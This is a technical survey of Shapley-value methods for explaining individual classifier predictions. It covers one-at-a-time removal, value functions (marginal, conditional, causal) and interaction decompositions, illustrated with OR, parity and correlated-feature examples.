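# Explaining a single classification by the effects of subsets of feature values and their interactions

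## What is explained, and why testing one feature at a time is not enough

A classifier is a model, learned from labelled examples, that takes an input and assigns a probability to each of several classes. Banks use classifiers to flag fraudulent payments, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a cancer will return. Many of the most accurate classifiers, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, produce answers without explanations. Feature attribution methods try to explain a particular answer by assigning each item of information in the input a number that shows how much it raised or lowered the probability of a class.

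Many of these methods hide some of the input's values, run the classifier again, and record how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such published methods. They traced the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing a case where it is present with an otherwise similar case where it is absent. Some of the 26 are global and describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set. Local methods explain the prediction for one input, such as a single patient's diagnosis.

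Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, introduce local explanation with a passenger on the Titanic. Three facts about her are available: she was female, an adult, and travelling third class. The prior probability of survival, before any of these facts, is 32%. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of one another within each class, gives her a 67% chance. The explanation consists of three signed numbers. Being female has the largest contribution and the only positive one. Travelling third class lowers her chance, and being an adult lowers it slightly. (She did survive.)

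Naive Bayes makes this easy because it multiplies one factor per feature, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum whose terms can serve as the contributions. Most classifiers can't be broken down this way. A method that needs only inputs and outputs can explain any of them in the same format, which also lets a user compare models. For the same passenger, a neural network predicted a lower chance of survival than naive Bayes did, and the attributions showed that the difference came from a much larger negative contribution from third class. In another of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's examples, a decision tree and a random forest, which is an ensemble of many trees, both classified an animal as a bird. The decision tree relied only on the animal's feathers, while the random forest also used its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair.

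These numbers describe the model, which may be wrong. When Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a support vector machine overfit a data set whose features had no relation to the class, the resulting explanation gave weight to irrelevant feature values. An explanation that reflects the model's mistakes is useful for checking the model, but it calls for care if the goal is to learn why people survived shipwrecks.

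### Terms and notation

The *instance* is the input whose classification needs explaining, written x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each xᵢ is a *feature value*, the value that feature i takes in that instance ("sex = female"), and N is the set of all n features. The user first picks one class to explain, usually the predicted one, and f(x) is the model's output for that class. This choice determines what the sign of a contribution means. If Štrumbelj and Kononenko had explained "did not survive" and measured contributions in probability, every contribution would have kept its size and changed its sign, because the probabilities of the two classes add up to one.

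A *coalition* S is a subset of the features whose values stay known while the rest are removed. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where each coalition of players can earn a certain amount. The *value function* v corresponds to those earnings, and v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. When all features are known, v(N) = f(x). The explanation measures change from the baseline v(∅), which is the prediction when no features are known.

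Most classifiers cannot run on an incomplete input, so v must include a rule for filling the gaps, such as averaging the output over possible replacement values. The reference input or distribution that supplies the replacements is the *baseline*. The rule also affects the starting point, which is the 32% survival rate in the Titanic picture. An average that gave equal weight to every combination of sex, age group and travelling class would generally produce a different starting point.

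An *attribution* is a list of numbers φ₁, …, φₙ, one per feature value. Many methods, though not all, make the numbers add up to the change they are meant to explain:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅)

This property is called *efficiency*, or completeness. Štrumbelj and Kononenko write Δ(S) for v(S) − v(∅), so their formulas apply here with v(S) − v(∅) in place of Δ(S).

### Hiding one value at a time

The obvious way to score a feature value is to hide it and see what happens. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, built a general method on this, known as EXPLAIN. In the notation above, its basic score for feature i is

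v(N) − v(N \ {i}),

the prediction with everything known minus the prediction with everything known except feature i.

*Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes how EXPLAIN scores a feature value. For a categorical feature, EXPLAIN substitutes each possible category into the instance in turn, keeps the other features fixed, and runs the classifier. It then averages the outputs, weighting each by the prior probability of its category, and subtracts the average from the original prediction to get the score. For a numerical feature, it divides the range into intervals and uses their midpoints as the substitutes. A positive score means that the value supported the class, and a negative score means that it counted against the class. Variants of the method report the change in log-odds or in information rather than in probability.

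Hiding one feature at a time takes little computation, since n features require only n reduced predictions besides the original one. It is also exactly right for additive models, an important group in which a feature's contribution does not depend on the values of the others. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give the example f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At the point (1/2, 1/3), the first feature contributes +1 and the second −1. The average prediction is 4, and the prediction at this point is 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. Hiding each feature in turn recovers these contributions because the model is additive.

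EXPLAIN can identify the relevant features in some models that are far from additive. Robnik-Šikonja's own example has four binary features, and the class is the parity of the first three (1 if an odd number of them equal 1, otherwise 0). The fourth feature is irrelevant. For the instance (1, 0, 1, 1), a perfect model gives class 0 a probability of 1. Hiding any of the first three values lowers that probability to 0.5, and hiding the fourth leaves it unchanged, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But the scores add up to 1.5, while the prediction is only 0.5 above its baseline.

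### Where it fails

Suppose the model computes logical OR, which gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and the instance is (1, 1). Hiding either value leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1, so both features score zero. Taken at face value, these scores mean that neither input affected the result.

If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the value function gives v(∅) = 3/4, since three of the four combinations give 1. The coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2} all have value 1. EXPLAIN compares v({1, 2}) with v({2}) and with v({1}), and finds no difference. It never evaluates the empty coalition, which is the only one with a different value.

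The opposite approach reveals one value at a time and scores each feature by v({i}) − v(∅). Covert and colleagues list this as a separate method, used mainly for selecting features. It gives both inputs of the OR a positive score, but counts the same rise of 1/4 twice. On the parity problem, it gives all three relevant features a score of zero, because knowing any one of their values leaves the probability at 0.5.

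| Example | Rise to explain, v(N) − v(∅) | Scores from hiding one value | Scores from revealing one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 1) | 1/4 | 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Parity at (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The zero scores from EXPLAIN are correct, because losing one input of the OR would make no difference while the other is still available. A user deciding whether to pay for one more medical test might want to know this. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the inputs are irrelevant, since each is dispensable only when the other is available.

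The same problem occurs with trained models. In the Monks1 benchmark, the class is 1 if the first two attributes are equal or if the fifth attribute is 1. In their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko examined a neural network's prediction for an instance that meets both conditions. The network had learned both, and changing any single attribute leaves at least one satisfied, so a one-at-a-time method would give every feature a score of zero. Naive Bayes cannot represent the equality of two attributes and had learned only the role of the fifth, so its prediction would probably be easier to explain by hiding single values, even though the neural network had learned more.

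Duplicated information, like a rule with "or" in it, can make testing one feature at a time misleading. Real data often contain the same information twice, and a model may use both copies. Štrumbelj and Kononenko built a data set in which two of the five features duplicated two others. A neural network used both features in each pair, while an ensemble of decision trees used only one, although the two models predicted equally well. Hiding a single feature tends to understate its role in a model like the neural network, because the model can still use the duplicate.

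Philosophers call this difficulty overdetermination. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, then removing just one throw would not have saved the bottle. Testing the throws one at a time therefore identifies neither as a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies this point to research in which investigators switch off individual components of a neural network to find out what they do. Redundant components are common in these networks, and some are backups that take over only after another is removed. The paper argues that investigators are not guaranteed to find the full mechanism unless they try all combinations.

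*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a single unit in a language model, one that distinguished function words from content words, changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had distributed the same feature over many units. *ModelLens* (2026) found a similar overlap between inputs to a system that recommends machine-learning models for a given task. A model's name and its written description each helped considerably alone but added less when combined, and leaving out one input at a time obscured this overlap. The first result is about internal units and the second is about performance over a data set, so neither concerns the input features of a single classification. They do suggest that the problem in the OR example also arises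 in practice.

### Observing every subset

Hiding two values at once would solve the OR problem only for two inputs. With three inputs all equal to 1, the result stays the same when any two are hidden, so testing single values and pairs would again give only zeros. Testing groups up to any fixed size would fail in the same way if enough inputs are redundant. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, therefore proposed observing how the prediction changes for every subset of the feature values, from the empty set to the full instance.

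Evaluating every coalition captures every effect that v can measure. If a value matters only when some other value is missing, or only when three others are present, comparing some pair of coalitions will reveal it. But n features have 2ⁿ subsets, so ten features give 1,024 coalitions, twenty give about a million, and thirty give more than a billion. The largest data set in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 experiments, on heart arrhythmia, has 279 features and so about 10⁸⁴ coalitions. Nobody can read a list of 2ⁿ predictions, either. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore divided the changes among the subsets that produced them, then split each joint effect equally among the features involved. Each feature's total is its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the earnings of a group.

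The first half of the work leading from EXPLAIN to today's standard tools came largely from one group in Ljubljana. EXPLAIN appeared in 2008, the same year as a similar one-at-a-time method by Lemaire and colleagues. The all-subsets method followed in 2009. Štrumbelj and colleagues obtained v(S) by retraining the classifier on only the features in S, which required access to the training data and a new model for every subset. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped the retraining, proved the link to the Shapley value, and replaced the full enumeration with random sampling. This method is called IME. Their follow-up paper, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, covered both classification and regression and made the sampling more efficient. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods all express a prediction as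 a base value plus one term per feature, and that the Shapley value is the only solution of that form that meets three conditions, including efficiency. They named the scores SHAP and credited Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling procedure as one way to estimate them. *midr* (2025) describes the Python library shap as the most widely recognised implementation.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the uniqueness result with its assumptions, one of which is that the value function is already fixed. Two people who apply the Shapley value to the same model and instance can therefore still get different scores if they fill in the hidden values differently.

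## How a feature value is removed from the input

A classifier needs a complete input, so every value function includes a rule for replacing the removed values, and Shapley scores depend on that rule. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared the ways researchers had constructed value functions and found that the scores differed greatly. In their view, the Shapley value's uniqueness theorem was therefore meaningless as a reason to prefer any one method.

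Most methods in use apply one of five definitions of removal. In the formulas below, x_S is the instance's values on the features in S, X is a random input from the data, and X_rest is X's values on the features outside S.

### Five definitions of v(S)

The oldest is the retraining method of 2009, where f_S is the classifier trained on S alone:

v(S) = f_S(x_S)

Training a separate classifier on each subset of the n features avoids having to replace the missing values. But the scores describe all 2ⁿ classifiers, not just the one the user has, and they depend on how the learning algorithm performs with fewer features.

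Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced retraining in 2010 with an average of the original classifier's output over the values that the removed features could take:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, y_rest) over all combinations y_rest, with equal weights

The average weights all values equally to avoid assuming that some matter more than others. It therefore gives a first-class child as much weight as a third-class adult, although the Titanic carried far more third-class adults.

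A third option is to replace removed values with those of one reference input x′, such as a black image or an average customer:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

This *fixed baseline* takes one run of the model per coalition, but the results depend heavily on the choice of x′. For the OR model at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a Shapley value of 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 1) gives both zero because it is identical to the input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a feature whose value matches the baseline gets no credit. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a picture of a black cat all score zero.

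*Marginal averaging* uses many reference inputs, drawn from the data:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

In practice, a program takes a sample of training rows, replaces each row's values for S with the instance's, and averages the model's outputs. The removed features stay correlated with one another but no longer depend on x_S. Some methods draw each removed feature separately, which removes those correlations too. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice can change the result. For example, if a model multiplies two binary features that are both 1 in half the rows and both 0 in the rest, the starting prediction, before either feature is known, is 0.5 if they are drawn jointly and 0.25 if they are drawn separately.

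*Conditional averaging* uses only inputs that agree with the instance on S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

With enough discrete data, conditional averaging takes the model's average output over the training rows that match the instance on the features being kept. It is also called observational or on-manifold averaging, while marginal averaging is also called interventional, random-baseline or off-manifold averaging.

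### A model that uses one of two correlated features

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so its output does not depend on x₂. For the instance (1, 1), the prediction to explain is 1, while the average prediction is 0.

The two averages differ only for the coalition {2}. Under marginal averaging, the average of x₁ stays at 0 when x₂ = 1 is known. Under conditional averaging, it rises to 0.8 because x₂ = 1 is evidence about x₁.

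| Rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6, 0.4 |

With two features, the Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which they can become known. In the conditional row, if x₂ comes first, it adds 0.8 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.2. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing. The averages are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. At the instance (1, −1), where the prediction is still 1, the same calculation gives 1.4 and −0.4, so x₂, which the model ignores, appears to count against the prediction.

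If x₁ were also the model's training target, retraining would give the conditional scores in this example, because the best prediction from x₂ = 1 alone is 0.8. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives the marginal scores.

### When the definitions agree

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) show when the last three definitions coincide in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. If the features are independent, conditional and marginal averaging are the same, because x_S carries no information about the other features. If the model is linear, marginal averaging equals using a fixed baseline at the feature means, because the average output of a linear function is its output at the average input. All three agree if the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature when the others are fixed, as x₁x₂ is.

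Conditional averaging can disagree with the other methods even for a linear model, as the example above shows. With coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, the marginal score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) regardless of correlations, while the conditional score also depends on the coefficients of correlated features. Conditional averaging can also produce a joint effect where the model has none. In the example, x₁ alone adds 1 and x₂ alone adds 0.8, but together they add only 1. The shortfall of 0.8 comes from the dependence between the features in the data, since the model is additive.

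Correlations between features can affect marginal averaging too. If the model contains the product x₁x₂, its average prediction includes the covariance of the two features, and so do differences measured from that average.

### The case for each average

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because this average was hard to compute, they assumed independent features and used the marginal average as an approximation. In 2019, two groups objected to the mismatch between the definition and the approximation and proposed opposite remedies.

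Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the definition and tried to improve the approximation. They argued that the conditional average is the best estimate of f(x), by squared error, when only x_S is known. They warned that assuming independence could produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. The conditional distribution is seldom known, so they estimated it, for instance by fitting a normal distribution or by giving more weight to training rows that resemble the instance on S. Their software is still in development, and *shapr* (2025), which describes the current version, repeats the warning about marginal scores for highly dependent features.

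Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting an input to a value and observing the output shows that input's effect, and setting one input of a program leaves the others unchanged, even if the corresponding features are strongly correlated in the world. In Judea Pearl's causal calculus, this operation is written do(X_S = x_S), to distinguish setting the features to those values from observing that they have them. For the inputs of a program, this intervention gives exactly the marginal average. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with conditional averaging using f = x₁ and two binary features that are always equal. At (1, 1), conditional averaging gives half of the credit to x₂, which the model doesn't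 use.

The Shapley value guarantees a score of zero to any player that contributes nothing. Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi both explain that this guarantee applies to v, not to f. In the conditional version x₂ changes v, so the theorem holds, but a user who wants to know about f may be misled. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten features, and conditional averaging gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

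The same data showed a second weakness. If every value in an instance is unique in the training set, the only matching row is the instance itself. Then v(S) = f(x) for every coalition except the empty one, and all features get equal scores. Continuous measurements often come close to this, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten scores identical. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a value must be to count as a match.

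Sundararajan and Najmi also say that conditional scores fail to add up when two models are added together. This objection seems less damaging, because in their example they score each model using only the feature it depends on, and the combined model using both. If both features are included throughout, the scores do add up. The example does show that conditional scores depend on which features the user includes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, observed this in a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on health survey data without body mass index. Adding body mass index to the features to be explained gave it a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the others, although the model had not changed.

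Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, for which they prove a uniqueness theorem in terms of f. They regard the need to choose a baseline as partly an advantage. For example, an applicant refused a loan cannot change their age, so the baseline can have the same age as the applicant, and the explanation will then cover only things the applicant could change. Where no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over many.

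### What happens on unrealistic inputs

Marginal averaging often runs the model on inputs that could not occur. If the data contain height and weight, it may combine a toddler's height with an adult's weight. The model was never trained to give sensible outputs for such inputs, but those outputs still affect the scores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the method removes pixels by blacking them out, this tendency may strongly affect the explanation of a real dog picture.

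Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much harm marginal averaging does in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. (The data manifold is the region of input space that real data occupy.) They generated 10,000 points, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden bit. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite bit. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal averaging failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional averaging failed far less often. Marginal averaging failed because mixing values from different points broke the usual pattern, so the detector flagged many of the mixtures as outliers too.

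This is stronger evidence than most in the dispute, because the right answer did not come from either definition. Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments and found marginal scores more accurate for linear models, but they measured accuracy by the distance from the marginal score itself, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), where αⱼ is the coefficient of feature j. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy as closeness to the conditional scores, so neither set of experiments could have favoured the other side. However, Frye and colleagues knew the true distribution of their synthetic data, so their conditional averages avoided the estimation problems that arise in practice.

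Their second experiment tested for hidden reliance on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks' predictions matched on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data set, the marginal scores gave sex no importance in the second network, while the conditional scores were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues take this as a failure of marginal averaging, since a network could keep its bias by using the other features to predict a person's sex.

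Sundararajan and Najmi consider a similar case and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a fairness rule forbids a model from using a feature, and the model complies. Conditional averaging may still give the feature a large score, leading an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses it. Both readings are reasonable. The marginal score correctly shows whether the network uses the entry for sex, while the conditional score reflects how much a person's sex reveals about the network's prediction.

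*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that is harder for defenders of marginal averaging to answer. The attacker builds a model that decides entirely by a sensitive feature, such as race, on realistic inputs, but behaves differently on the unrealistic mixtures that marginal averaging produces. Race then receives no credit in the scores. But the model does use race for every real applicant, so the explanation is wrong about the model's behaviour on the inputs that matter.

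Chen and colleagues proposed choosing between marginal and conditional scores according to the purpose of the explanation. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". To illustrate the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan records and let hypothetical applicants change up to ten features to average values, starting with those that had the highest scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when applicants followed the marginal scores than when they followed the conditional ones. This was almost inevitable, because for a linear model the marginal score is the change in output from setting a feature to its mean.

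Their second experiment used activity measurements for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because genes the lasso had dropped still received credit. This helps a biologist decide which genes to test next. An elastic net, which tends to keep correlated features together, spread the credit within the model itself, so the choice of learning method can partly replace conditional averaging.

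### Causal value functions

Conditional averaging treats all correlations alike, whatever produced them. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define v with an intervention in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues write the same formula, but their intervention changes only the model's inputs, so the formula reduces to the marginal average. Heskes and colleagues let the intervention also change whatever the features influence in reality. If setting the season changes the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, then the season's score includes this indirect effect. Marginal scores include only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues point out that marginal scores therefore explain a 13-degree day the same way in autumn and winter, although that temperature is cold for autumn and warm for winter.

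Their results for two features, applied to the earlier example with f = x₁ and correlation 0.8, show how the scores depend on where the correlation comes from:

| Source of the correlation | Causal scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.6, 0.4 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1, 0 |
| A third factor causes both | 1, 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0.6, 0.4 |

The marginal scores are (1, 0) and the conditional scores are (0.6, 0.4) in all four cases. A causal version credits the unused feature only if changing it would change the feature that the model uses.

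Another group of methods, *asymmetric* Shapley values, builds in causal knowledge by counting only the orders in which causes become known before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁ in the example, x₂ always comes first and the scores are (0.2, 0.8), so the root cause gets full credit for its indirect effect. Heskes and colleagues object that adding a causal link of zero strength can change these scores. For a model that computes exclusive OR on two independent binary inputs, the ordinary scores are 1/4 each when the output is 1, but declaring that x₁ precedes x₂ changes them to 0 and 1/2.

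*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies asymmetric scores to gene data, says that restricting the orders makes no difference under marginal averaging. This is true of additive models but not in general, as the exclusive OR example shows.

Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, work with a version that replaces the model's output by the outcome itself:

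v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Y might be a patient's level of pain, for example, and each score would be the part of its difference from the average attributed to one cause, such as smoking or medication. These scores explain an outcome in the world, as a causal model represents it, and they don't require a classifier.

All causal versions need a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, and these influences are often unknown. Even with a graph, unobserved common causes can make it impossible to work out the effect of an intervention from observational data. The scores are valid only if this can be done for all 2ⁿ interventions that v covers, and checking each one could take a long time. Witter and colleagues proved that checking the n interventions on single features is enough. They also use the graph to avoid redundant work. If every path from x₁ to the outcome passes through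 x₃, then fixing x₁ as well as x₃ has no further effect, so the coalitions {x₃} and {x₁, x₃} have the same value.

### Compromises and current practice

Taufiq and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both averages. They intervene as Janzing and colleagues do, but discard any resulting input that falls outside a region Z where real data lie:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

A separate classifier can judge which inputs belong to Z. This blocks the attack by Slack and colleagues, because the model's behaviour outside Z no longer matters. However, it doesn't fully solve the problem of unused features. In the example with f = x₁, if Z were a narrow band around the line x₁ = x₂, setting x₂ to 1 would leave only inputs with x₁ close to 1, and the scores would be about (0.5, 0.5).

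An earlier compromise multiplied the model's output by the density of the data, so that improbable inputs contributed little to the scores. Taufiq and colleagues object that the scores then explain this product rather than the model. For two independent standard normal features and the model exp(x₁²/2), multiplying by the density cancels x₁, so the only feature the model uses gets a score of zero.

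A conditional average is the function of x_S closest to f in squared error, so it is an orthogonal projection of f. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) proposes using oblique projections instead, which map f onto the same set of functions but along a direction that accounts for the dependence between features. It treats the choice of v as a choice of how to represent the model.

Marginal averaging is now largely the standard choice in software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision trees and their ensembles, use it by default. One reason is that conditional scores can be computationally intractable even for a single decision tree, as Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Conditional averaging also does not solve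 every problem that correlated features cause. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated features have equal effects on the outcome, equally good models can still rank them in opposite orders.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to the people who read the scores. They compared eight variants, including fixed, uniform, marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. The screen layout and method of computation stayed the same. No variant did best on all the technical measures, and none made participants' decisions more accurate than seeing no explanation, although explanations made them more confident. The conditional variant was an approximation that gave more weight to similar cases, so better estimates might have helped.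 The study also tested only decisions about individual cases, where an analyst may manage well without scores. It did not test audits of a model for hidden reliance on sex or race, where the two averages can lead to opposite conclusions.

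## Splitting a prediction among subsets and sharing it among features

A removal rule gives a prediction v(S) for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, but an attribution has only n scores. The 2010 method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko computes these scores by splitting the change in the prediction among subsets of features and then sharing each subset's part equally among its members. The sharing step discards most of the information in v, all of which is still present after the split.

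### Interaction contributions

The quantity to split is the prediction difference Δ(S) = v(S) − v(∅), which is how far the prediction moves when the values in S become known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko assume that every subset W may contribute an amount of its own, I(W), and that Δ(S) is the total contribution of all the subsets inside S:

Δ(S) = Σ I(W), over all W ⊆ S

The empty set contributes nothing, so I(∅) = 0. For a single value, the equation reduces to I({1}) = Δ({1}). For a pair, it becomes

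Δ({1, 2}) = I({1}) + I({2}) + I({1, 2})

so the pair's own contribution is whatever remains of its effect after subtracting the two single effects. The same subtraction works for a subset of any size:

I(S) = Δ(S) − Σ I(W), over all W inside S except S itself

A program can compute the interaction contributions of single values first, then those of pairs, and so on up to the full set. Each step finds one new contribution by subtracting numbers already known. This always gives exactly one result, so every value function has exactly one set of interaction contributions. Adding them up recovers v.

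Writing out the recursion in full gives an alternating sum:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |W|) Δ(W), over all W ⊆ S

For three features, this means adding Δ for the triple, subtracting Δ for each of the three pairs, and adding Δ for each of the three single values. Game theorists call the results Harsanyi dividends. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) applies them to an AI system's stored memories and describes a dividend as the part of v that the members of a subset create jointly and no smaller subset creates.

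### OR and parity in full

Take the OR model at (1, 1) again. Its prediction rises from 3/4 to 1 as soon as either input is known, so

Δ({1}) = Δ({2}) = Δ({1, 2}) = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4

I({1}) = I({2}) = 1/4

I({1, 2}) = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4

Adding the two single effects counts the rise of 1/4 twice, and the interaction of −1/4 corrects this. Each input gets half of the interaction, so its score is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. The two scores add up to the rise of 1/4.

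In the parity problem, the probability stays at 1/2 until all three relevant values are known, when it rises to 1. Every coalition that lacks one of them therefore has Δ = 0, and the triple has Δ = 1/2. The only non-zero interaction contribution is I({1, 2, 3}) = 1/2. Adding the irrelevant fourth feature to the triple leaves Δ at 1/2, so I({1, 2, 3, 4}) = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The three relevant features share the triple's contribution equally, so each gets 1/6, and the fourth gets 0.

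Hiding one value at a time gave each relevant feature the full 1/2. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the same situation to explain why a group cannot pay each member what it would lose without them. If the group earns 1 when everyone takes part and 0 otherwise, it loses 1 when any member leaves, but it does not earn enough to pay every member 1.

The negative interaction in OR reflects redundancy, and the positive one in parity reflects synergy, but these readings depend on the direction of the single effects. If the user explains the class "result is 0" for the same OR, each single contribution becomes −1/4 and the interaction becomes +1/4, although the inputs are just as redundant. In a pair, an interaction whose sign is opposite to that of the two single effects indicates redundancy better than a negative sign alone.

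The contributions of larger groups are harder to interpret. For an OR of three inputs that all equal 1, every non-empty coalition has Δ = 1/8. Each single input contributes 1/8, each pair −1/8, and the triple +1/8. The triple's contribution is positive, even though any one input would be enough, because the contributions of the singles and pairs sum to zero, which leaves the full 1/8 to the triple. Each input's final score is 1/24, a third of the rise.

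### The same decomposition in statistics

Statisticians have long used a similar split, called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), for whole functions. It writes f as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The functional ANOVA term for a subset S is the average of f over the features outside S, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of S. This is the recursion above, applied to functions instead of numbers. Fumagalli and colleagues show that I(S) for an instance equals this term evaluated at that instance. Both recursions are cases of Möbius inversion, a general theorem about sums over subsets.

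For OR with independent, evenly distributed inputs, the decomposition is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3/4 + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) − (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

At (1, 1), the last three terms are 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4, as before. At (0, 1), the same formula gives −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the first input scores −1/8 and the second 3/8. The result is still 1, but now only the second input is responsible for it, and the first counts slightly against it.

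When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f. In this example, each of the three terms accounts for a third of that variance. When the features are dependent, the variances no longer do, but the terms still add up to the prediction for each instance.

The decomposition is unique only once v is fixed. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0) instead of an average, the same OR splits into x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The contributions at (1, 1) are then 1, 1 and −1, which produce the scores of 1/2 mentioned earlier. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that each way of writing f as a sum over subsets matches exactly one value function, as long as v(N) = f(x) and v(S) depends only on the instance's values in S. The choice of how to remove features therefore also determines what counts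 as an interaction.

### Why equal shares give the Shapley value

Štrumbelj and Kononenko divide each interaction equally because it would not exist if any of its members were missing, so they hold the members equally responsible. Feature i's score is then

φᵢ = Σ I(W) / |W|, over all W that contain i

They prove that this equals the formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all S without i, where s = |S|

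The proof replaces each I(W) by its alternating sum and counts how often each Δ appears. Take a coalition S without i, and let k = n − s − 1 be the number of features that are neither in S nor equal to i. Δ(S ∪ {i}) appears in the interaction contribution of every set made by adding some of those k features to S ∪ {i}. There are C(k, a) ways to add a of them, where C(k, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from k. Each such set has the sign (−1)^a and divides its contribution by s + 1 + a. The total coefficient is

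Σ (−1)^a C(k, a) / (s + 1 + a), for a from 0 to k

This sum equals the integral of x^s (1 − x)^k from 0 to 1, because expanding the bracket and integrating term by term produces the same fractions. This standard integral equals s! k! / n!, which is Shapley's weight. Δ(S) gets the same coefficient with a minus sign, and combining the two terms gives the formula. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) presents the same calculation line by line.

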